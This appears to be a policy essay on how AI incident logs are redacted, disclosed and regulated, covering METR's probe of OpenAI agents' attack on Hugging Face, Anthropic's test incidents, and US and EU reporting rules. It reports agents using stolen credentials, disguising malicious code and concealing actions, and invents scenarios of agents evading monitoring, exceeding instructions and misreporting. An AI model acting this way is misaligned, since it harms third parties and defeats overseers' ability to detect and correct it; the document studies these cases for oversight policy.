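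GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reader, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and gave the code a harmless-sounding description. The reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first had made the conduct sound too serious, since other agents on the board had approved it. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had. A model from a different developer might have missed different things, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential logs to a competitor or running the model on OpenAI's computers.

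### What OpenAI kept out of the report

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and when it did, the two sides tried to agree on how to tell readers what kind of information was missing.

The most important material removed was the agents' raw reasoning. The private report that METR gave OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose original meaning was unclear.

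OpenAI gave the same reason for removing some figures, parts of a few agents' names, and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR also left out several search terms because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. Neither organization cited danger to the public as a reason for these omissions.

Marking the paraphrases is good practice because it shows readers where they are relying on someone else's wording. But a paraphrase of a chain of thought is an interpretation, and nobody can challenge METR's interpretation without seeing the original passage.

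The report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This statement is useful because METR would have had to change it if OpenAI had insisted on removing an important fact and refused to let METR describe the gap. Readers would then have known that something important was missing, though not what it was.

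The statement is also narrow. It covers information that METR judged important to its conclusions on seven agreed questions. A regulator asking whether OpenAI could have caught the agents earlier might consider quite different facts important.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a similar statement covering all four companies. Reasoning extracts were also cut from METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. In an online comment, METR's Sato listed the redactions: some longer extracts, details of an "assurance checklist", and context about an interim report. Sato said none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and considered this kind of company review reasonable for a public document that was not meant as formal oversight.

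### METR's relations with the companies

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted the free credits. Its need for future access was a more serious pressure. METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good working relationships with AI companies. The investigators also knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. METR acknowledges that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive claims.

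OpenAI also commented on more than confidential information. After its feedback, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

METR deserves credit for disclosing this. Nothing in the report suggests that it changed a finding to please OpenAI, and the report includes plenty that a company would rather not publish. But emphasis and tone affect what most people take away from a long technical document, and readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. An investigator with a legal right to the logs would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

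### Anthropic's published transcript

Anthropic released more raw evidence but less interpretation by outsiders. Its four incidents spanned seven test runs. In its July post, Anthropic promised to publish within a week a "lightly redacted" transcript of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations and said it would work to release them when it could.

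On 10 August, members of the US Congress led by Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, also asked Anthropic for the logs as part of a request for information. Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that Anthropic had not released the logs. He objected in particular to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents, which he called "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs.

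A week after that letter, Anthropic published its second assessment and announced that it was releasing the PyPI transcript as a PDF and on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also reported that the filters that block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents. Another set of filters, which checks actions in the Claude Code programming tool when it works with less supervision, would have stopped two of them. These results are more informative than an assurance, but outsiders can compare them with the transcript for only one of the incidents.

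Anthropic published the transcript of the run it considers the most worrying of the four incidents for what it revealed about the model's behaviour. The July post described the Opus 4.7 incident as having the most serious impact, because the model reached a real company's database containing several hundred rows of data. The four transcripts from that incident are among those Anthropic withheld.

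"Lightly redacted" is also a weak assurance, because the importance of what was removed doesn't depend on its length. In the transcript of a software attack, one missing line might be a password that no auditor needs, or it might be output that should have been enough for the model to identify its target as real.

Anthropic's reason for withholding the other transcripts was persuasive in July. The models had got into the organisations' systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations it then knew about. By September it had notified everyone affected. Once those organisations have repaired their systems, the main remaining reason is to protect their identities, and consistent false names might be enough for that. A company that withholds material for a temporary reason should also set a date for reviewing that decision.

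Anthropic has given METR broader access than OpenAI did. Their agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR's list of updates (2026), which runs to 5 November, does not include a report on the incidents.

### Redactions in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy whose current version took effect in July, requires a report every three to six months on whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. The grounds for removing material from the public version include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

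Anthropic (2025) gave only two grounds for removing text from an earlier report, its pilot report on sabotage by AI models. Either the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it was commercially sensitive and publishing it would bring too little public benefit. Anthropic showed all the removed text to METR and an internal team, and asked both whether removing it was appropriate. METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March.

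Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much larger and in some respects very open. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report revealed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so staff could find suspicious chats only by reviewing the raw transcripts.

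Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might be dual-use.

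These figures describe a serious lapse without including anything a misuser could copy. Readers still have to trust Anthropic's staff and model about what the conversations contained. An outside reviewer might not have found the problem earlier either, since Anthropic admits that it did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

### The incident that Anthropic removed

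Anthropic removed another incident from the August report entirely. Readers know something about its importance because the company had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft and then published the review. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and The Next Web reports that the model had access to internal documents, code and staff Slack conversations.

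Claude found the section it reviewed largely faithful to the evidence, but thought one part was more reassuring than the full record justified. It also criticized the repeated failure of a system for keeping certain material out of training data. Claude judged the removed incident to be among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have included an abstracted version.

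Anthropic called the criticisms fair, including the third, which was about the redaction. It said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail.

A review by the company's own model is not independent, as Claude pointed out at the start. A few weeks later, Anthropic also found biased reasoning in the same model, Mythos 5. But Claude criticised the company that had commissioned the review, and it had seen the original. Its objection deserves an answer, even if nobody should treat the review as an audit.

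An abstracted account might state what kind of task the model had, which rule it broke, how staff noticed and what they changed. If even that would reveal too much, Anthropic could explain in a sentence why it was withholding the account. The figures on the contractor chats show that the company can describe a sensitive episode this way.

The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much embarrassing material Anthropic had chosen to disclose. The overall verdict was moderately positive, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst material. The removed incident makes that assumption difficult to check.

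### Who reviews the redactions

Anthropic's policy describes a demanding form of outside review, in which the reviewer receives the whole report except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic may not withhold a passage from the reviewer merely because it is sensitive or might leak. The reviewer assesses how much Anthropic removed from the public version, whether its reasons are sound, whether it balanced them fairly against the public's interest in openness, and whether any removal bears on the reviewer's disagreements with the report. Reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish any criticism.

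Anthropic has to commission such a review only if it has concluded that a model in the report has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the report is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can decide that a report is significantly redacted. The trust can also request a review in other cases, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.

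METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the section on harmful behaviour by the models themselves. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

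Anthropic's veto matters even though it went unused, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows. If Anthropic had blocked this one, they might never have known it existed. METR's statement about redactions is reassuring about the review it accompanies, but it cannot show how many others a company has blocked.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had better terms. Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data with METR. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

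METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of mid-July. But Anthropic had said the models had not crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, and METR thought it plausible that they already had. If they had, Anthropic's misjudgement could have exempted it from a check on its redactions, because that threshold helps determine whether outside review is compulsory. Anthropic's employees are a partial safeguard, since the policy requires the company to share the unredacted report with at least 200 of them, and they can object if the public version leaves out too much.

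METR's favourable verdict in 2025 still has some value because it came from outsiders who had read the removed text. But it concerned passages in a different report, and it cannot justify removing an entire incident a year later. The October and November reviews covered separate sections of the August report, so neither assessed all of its redactions.

### When outsiders have the logs

A company has much less control over a disclosure when someone else has records of the same events. The UK AI Security Institute ran the tests in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, and published its first report on 4 August. Anthropic published its own assessment eleven weeks later, alongside a further independent report from the institute. Hugging Face published a timeline of the attack on its systems, which METR could compare with OpenAI's transcripts. The two matched on when the agents lost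 access.

After an incident involving a wiki, outside researchers removed personal data from the agents' logs and published them before OpenAI disclosed what had happened. OpenAI later promised a framework for reporting incidents. Such a framework matters most when nobody outside the company has logs, because the public then depends on the company to report the incident.

### How often danger was the reason

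The table compares the main disclosures.

| Disclosure | What the public got | What was withheld | Stated reason | Who decided | Outsiders with more access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | A redacted report | Some passages | Risk of misuse, or commercial sensitivity | Anthropic | METR |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | METR's report, with thirty raw reasoning excerpts | Most raw reasoning, some details of the model and some names | Mostly intellectual property; third parties for some names | Mostly OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
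| Anthropic's test incidents, July to September 2026 | Two company reports and one of seven transcripts | The other six transcripts | Protecting the affected organisations | Anthropic | METR, by agreement |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | A redacted report | Some passages and one whole incident | Policy allows legal, commercial, safety and privacy grounds | Anthropic | METR, for at least two sections |

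In withholding logs from the two sets of incidents, OpenAI mostly cited its intellectual property, and Anthropic cited the interests of the organisations its models had attacked. Neither company gave danger to the public as its main reason. Risk of misuse was one of two general grounds in Anthropic's 2025 report and is one of four in its current policy, but these lists do not show how often the company used each ground.

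The categories overlap, so this comparison may understate the role of danger. A transcript that shows how to enter a particular company's network is both a security risk and a third party's secret. Intellectual property can also be connected to proliferation, because competitors could train their own models on published reasoning. thezvi points out that a copy made this way might keep the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. That is a good argument against publishing an archive of raw reasoning, but a much weaker one for limiting METR to thirty short excerpts when it had wanted to print about a hundred, since even a hundred would be very little material for training a model.

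The sample is also small, and the companies chose most of it. A company that found a workable weapon design in one of its logs might never mention it, so the reasons given in public are a poor guide to how many dangerous logs exist.

Auditors can work around commercial secrecy more easily than around dangerous information. OpenAI could keep raw reasoning from its competitors while showing it to three investigators under an agreement. Showing investigators a weapon method would create a new risk, because it might leak from their computers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

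## Rules for the regulator's copy and the public's copy

METR could read unpublished logs from OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies agreed. Legislators have begun to require some disclosure, and most of their rules have the company send a confidential report to an authority and publish a shorter document without the sensitive parts. People who see only the public document depend on the authority to check the rest. The authority can do that only if its own copy is informative, but under the American laws that copy may be two sentences long.

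### An invented incident

Suppose a large AI developer asks an agent, built on a model it already sells, to cut the cost of its staff canteens. The agent breaks into the control system of a Belgian cold store that supplies them and turns off the freezers to save electricity. It then edits its own activity record to evade the developer's monitoring software. By morning, €300,000 worth of ice cream has melted. The log shows exactly how the agent broke in, and the same control software runs cold stores that hold vaccines.

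The developer discovers all this on 1 March 2027, when California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) should all have reporting rules in force.

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, they must report a *critical safety incident*, which means any of the following:

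- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A *catastrophic risk* comes to pass and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

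A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, so the companies could also use their reply to The New York Times about its transcripts as a reason not to report.

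New York's RAISE Act (New York Legislature, *A. 9449*) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same four categories.

Melted ice cream clearly falls short of three of them. The agent did deceive its developer, but the developer could reasonably argue that the episode did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and then it would not have to report to any of the three states. But if a night guard slips on the ice cream and breaks a wrist, the developer probably does have to report, because loss of control has caused an injury, even though a broken wrist is poor evidence of how dangerous a model is.

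### What the American authorities receive

Suppose the guard does break a wrist. The developer must report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, here by 4 March. California allows 15 days from discovery, here until 16 March. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

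The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and include a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer could write that an agent evaded monitoring and switched off a warehouse's refrigeration, and that a guard broke a wrist. None of the three laws requires the developer to send or keep the log.

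The laws' rule about keeping originals for five years covers documents that developers must publish, not interaction logs. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all the developers these laws cover must publish a report with each new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must keep the unredacted text and describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. Deleting the freezer log after 30 days would not break this rule, though it might break others, such as the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

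| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force on 5 December 2026 | Yes | No; starts 1 January 2027 | No; starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Yes, for companies that sign |
| What triggers a report | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception, as defined above | Same | Same | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach |
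| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Incident logs | No duty to keep or supply them | Same | Same | Describe the evidence; keep relevant information for five years |
| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Protecting safeguards and commercial secrets |
| Duty to explain redactions | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Same | Same | None stated |
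| Originals of redacted documents | Keep for five years | Same | Same, and longer for audit reports | The authority receives an unredacted model report |
| Public-records requests | Incident reports are exempt | Same | Same | No exemption in the code; EU confidentiality rules apply |

Only large developers face penalties for failing to report. These can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

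New York may eventually ask for more detail. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make rules.

### The auditor in Illinois

From 2028, each large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has followed its published framework and met the law's transparency rules. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets or public safety, the developer may insist that the auditor read the material on its premises, without copying it or taking notes.

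The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It sends the state the same redacted copy. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the auditor, a private firm paid by the developer, sees more than the public authority does. The law does forbid the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

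An auditor could reasonably ask for the freezer log, because the framework has to explain how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. But the developer might disagree that the log was necessary, or might already have deleted it.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose a *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply, but companies may comply in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce them in August 2026.

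Under the code, the developer would report the freezer incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The break-in would probably make the deadline 6 March, whether or not the guard was hurt. But "serious" is open to argument, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the code leaves open.

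The initial report sets out the chain of events, the harm, the developer's response and what material exists about the model's part in the incident. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the matter. A final report, due within 60 days after that, must include a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The AI Office should therefore learn what the agent's instructions were and that the agent edited its record. But it would be reading the developer's description of the log rather than the log itself, and the July account of Anthropic's test incidents showed how misleading such a description can be even when it is honest.

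The developer must keep the relevant information for at least five years. It may redact the incident report only as far as other EU law requires, so commercial secrecy alone doesn't appear to justify redaction.

Of the four sets of rules, only the code routinely requires companies to send transcripts to an authority, though these transcripts come from tests of the model. A company's report on each model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, plus any transcript that materially affects the assessment of a systemic risk. The AI Office can ask for more samples. It receives the whole report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove anything from the summary that would weaken its safeguards or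 reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require it to say what it has removed.

Outsiders can still ask the Commission for documents under the EU's general access law. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm public security or commercial interests, but in the case of commercial interests it must also consider whether an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The American exemptions for incident reports require no such test.

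### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also requires logging directly, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 does not specifically require a record of a model's written reasoning. The rule probably would not cover the freezer agent, because cutting canteen costs is not one of the high-risk uses.

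The logging rule does not apply yet. The EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

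The Article 73 duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty seems unlikely to have much effect before December 2027.

Article 73 sets deadlines similar to the code's: normally 15 days, ten after a death, and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The article also protects evidence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would help investigators who want to rerun a transcript.

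The omnibus also lets the AI Office inspect companies that build a product on their own general-purpose model. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine data and take copies. They could obtain actual logs this way, though many American developers may store theirs outside the EU. The AI Office must publish its enforcement decisions, including the parties' names and any penalties, so the public will at least see its conclusions.

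### Why American law may have missed the 2026 incidents

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face under any of the three state laws, even if all of them had been in force. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deception could have applied.

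Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by completing a test with stolen information, but they may just have used every means available. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, so the exception for such tests arguably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk somewhat, and a break-in with limited financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties.

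Their article appeared in July, before METR's investigation. METR's evidence of concealment makes deception much easier to establish, but it does not settle whether catastrophe had become more likely. Anthropic's test incidents fit the category even less well, since the company attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness.

A company needs the results of an investigation to know whether it must report an event, but reports are meant to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or a failure of safety measures, even if nobody has been harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) similarly counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

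A lower threshold would produce more reports, many of them trivial, and small state offices might struggle to read them. Arnold and Llerena respond that a low threshold is reasonable if the report is short. A company could send a brief notice at once and a fuller account after dealing with the emergency, or when officials ask for one. The authority would also need power to investigate, because nobody can list in advance every question a future incident will raise. For the freezer incident, the most useful addition would be a duty to preserve the log from the moment of discovery, which would take little effort and create no new copies.

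### Cockpit recordings

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, has long had to publish evidence from a record that it must keep confidential. A cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation, sometimes up to their deaths. Under section 1114 of title 49 of the US Code, the NTSB may not release the recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. It must do this at a public hearing or, if it holds none, when it releases most of its other factual reports.

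The public gets the relevant words and their timing, the flight data and the board's conclusion about the probable cause, but it doesn't get the pilots' private conversation or hear their voices, so it can't judge their tone. Representatives of the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union commonly help prepare the transcript, under a duty of confidentiality. They may well disagree about who was at fault, so each has a reason to object if the transcript favours someone else. A judge can listen to the recording in private and allow its use in a lawsuit, under a protective order, if the published parts are not enough for a fair trial.

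Pilots' unions have opposed cockpit cameras partly because they worry that recordings will leak or that employers and prosecutors will misuse them. Other critics think the companies are too close to the investigation. RAND researchers who reviewed the NTSB around 2000 warned of a conflict of interest, since a company that helps investigate a crash may also be defending a lawsuit over it. Victims' families have no equivalent role in preparing the transcript.

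The AI laws would be better if, as in this system, a public body decided what is relevant, instead of the company under investigation, and had to publish it at a definite stage of the inquiry. Confidentiality rules are also useless if the record isn't kept. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, investigators found that the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had overwritten the recording of the event.

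A cockpit transcript can leave out the most sensitive content, the voices of people about to die, and still show what the crew did. The comparison fails for the freezer log and the PyPI transcript, because publishing their relevant passages word for word would reveal the method of attack.

### Chemical-plant scenarios

US rules on accident scenarios for chemical plants address a danger more like that of an AI log, because attackers could use the information. The Clean Air Act requires plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to estimate how far a worst-case release would spread and how many people live within range. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had planned to put these scenarios on the internet, but the FBI and others objected that terrorists could search them for the deadliest targets. Congress restricted access in August 1999, and federal rules issued in 2000 provided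 for at least 50 reading rooms around the country where the public could view the scenarios.

Visitors show identification and sign in. They may take notes but may not make photocopies. Each month they can read the scenarios for ten plants anywhere in the country, plus those for any plant that could affect the area where they live or work. There are roughly 12,000 plants, so at ten a month one person would need about a century to read them all.

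These limits preserve much local accountability. Residents can find out what an accident at the nearest plant might do, and local emergency planners can use the scenarios. They weaken national accountability more, because a journalist can't gather the figures in a reasonable time to find out which company endangers the most people.

Right-to-know campaigners argued that the restrictions hid the danger without reducing it, and that publicity would push companies towards safer chemicals. In their 2000 assessments, the Justice Department concluded that putting the scenarios online would increase the risk of attack, while the EPA expected public access to encourage companies to prevent accidents.

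The reading rooms work mainly by preventing anyone from building a searchable list. A single scenario contains no instructions for rupturing a tank, so letting a visitor take notes on it is fairly safe. A monthly limit would do little to protect the freezer log, because a visitor could copy a short exploit into their notes. The limit would be more useful for a large archive of individually harmless transcripts.

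### The case for confidential reports

The main argument for confidential reporting is that people are more honest when it won't seriously harm them. Arnold and Llerena point out that, with disclosure still largely voluntary, companies that reveal more attract more scrutiny than those that reveal little. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

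Aviation offers some support for this argument. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database, so other pilots can learn from a mistake without exposing the person who made it.

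Keeping a log confidential also means limiting the number of copies. If four authorities each held the freezer log, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 3.9%. California's legislature made a version of this argument when it exempted incident reports from public-records requests because they might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

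### The case against

An authority that collects dangerous records becomes worth attacking. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had used to collect chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have accessed the data. If the agency that advises others on cybersecurity can be hacked, a state emergency office probably can be too.

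Under current rules, the state offices will hold little worth stealing because the reports they receive contain so little detail. Requiring full logs would make the reports more useful but also make the offices more attractive to thieves. An authority could avoid much of this tradeoff by inspecting the logs where the company keeps them, as the Illinois law allows auditors to do.

The other objection is that nobody can check the authority. If California's emergency office received the freezer report and ignored it, the public would have no right to see the report and might never learn that it existed. The office is allowed to pass reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, which provides some oversight, but it doesn't have to. From January 2027 it must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. If there are only two or three incidents a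 year, that report will either reveal which companies were involved or contain very little information.

Secrecy also excludes people who could help. Arnold and Llerena note that much of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from outside government, including from employees of OpenAI and its competitors who discussed it in public.

A blanket exemption also covers more than California's reason for it justifies. That reason may support hiding how the freezer agent broke in, but the public could safely read that the agent concealed its actions and that the monitoring failed. SB 53 does not require the emergency office to publish those facts, but the office could do so once the cold store had repaired its system, much as the NTSB publishes the relevant parts of a cockpit transcript.

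## Giving vetted readers access to dangerous records

Confidential reports give a public authority more information than the public gets, but many of the people best able to judge a dangerous log work in universities and security firms. In 2012, flu laboratories had good reasons to read the withheld bird flu methods, but no agency would decide which laboratories qualified. Since 2025, a small non-profit organisation has made such decisions for a study of AI-redesigned toxins. European regulators are trying to vet readers on a much larger scale, but have given almost nobody access.

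### How tiered access works

Suppose a zoo asks an AI agent to find out why the gate of the otter enclosure keeps sticking, and tells it to leave the other gates alone. The agent discovers a series of radio commands, ending in a six-digit service code, that opens every gate of that make, including those at hundreds of other zoos. At two in the morning it tries the commands on the wolf enclosure, which stands open for 40 seconds while the wolves sleep. It then reports only that the otter gate works again.

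The log's holder first classifies its contents. The commands are dangerous, the keepers' phone numbers are private, and most of the rest is harmless. The holder then defines access tiers, each containing what a group of readers needs to answer a particular question. A lock engineer needs the commands but not the phone numbers, so a higher tier need not include everything in the tiers below it.

Next, reviewers check each applicant's identity, employer and plans, whether they need the parts of the records they requested, and whether they can keep the material safe. These checks stop impostors but are much less effective against a genuine expert whose debts might tempt them to misuse the material, so the form of access matters too.

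The simplest way to give access is to hand over a copy, which lets readers use their own tools, but the holder loses control of it. Supervised reading, which METR's investigators had at OpenAI and the chemical reading rooms offer, keeps the file in one place. Readers can also send questions or a program for the holder to run on its own computers, and get back only the results. This protects the text only if someone checks the questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so a reader who could ask anything could work out the six-digit service code with 20 answers (2^20 is slightly more than the million possible codes).

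The holder records who opened which records and what questions they asked, so that it can investigate a leak or notice two applicants working together. A refused applicant should get the reasons and be able to appeal to someone who did not make the decision. The holder also sets a date for reviewing the classification. Once every zoo has installed an update that blocks the commands, the holder can publish them.

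### Redesigned toxins and DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order check each order against known dangerous sequences. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to generate thousands of variants of ricin, a poisonous protein. The tools changed the protein's sequence while trying to keep its shape, which largely determines what a protein does. Almost all the variants passed the companies' checks. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that Jacob Beal, whose team made one of the screening programs, ran 10,000 of the variants through it and caught almost none.

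The researchers treated the problem as a software flaw and told the affected companies privately. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalls that all the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. The team then extended the test to 72 proteins (62 controlled toxins and ten viral proteins) and told DNA companies worldwide in about July 2024. Nobody made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

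Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's account, far longer than the repair. Some experts the team consulted wanted full disclosure so that others could build defences, and some wanted none. The team released a cautious draft in December 2024. Reviewers for *Science* then asked for some of the sensitive details it had withheld, and The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first submission as too vague to reproduce.

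*Science* published the paper in October 2025. As summarised in *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025), it reports that AI-redesigned proteins could evade screening and that the patches greatly improved detection of those most likely to still work. The remaining material went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the non-profit organisation that now decides who may have it. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, describes three tiers:

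| Tier | Contents | What it would save a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The redesigned protein sequences | Setting up the design tools |
| Middle | The sequences, plus whether screening caught each one | Finding out which sequences get through |
| Highest | The code that produced them | Building the whole process, for any protein |

The middle tier adds only a column of yes-or-no results to the lowest tier, but that column would show a malicious reader which attempts worked.

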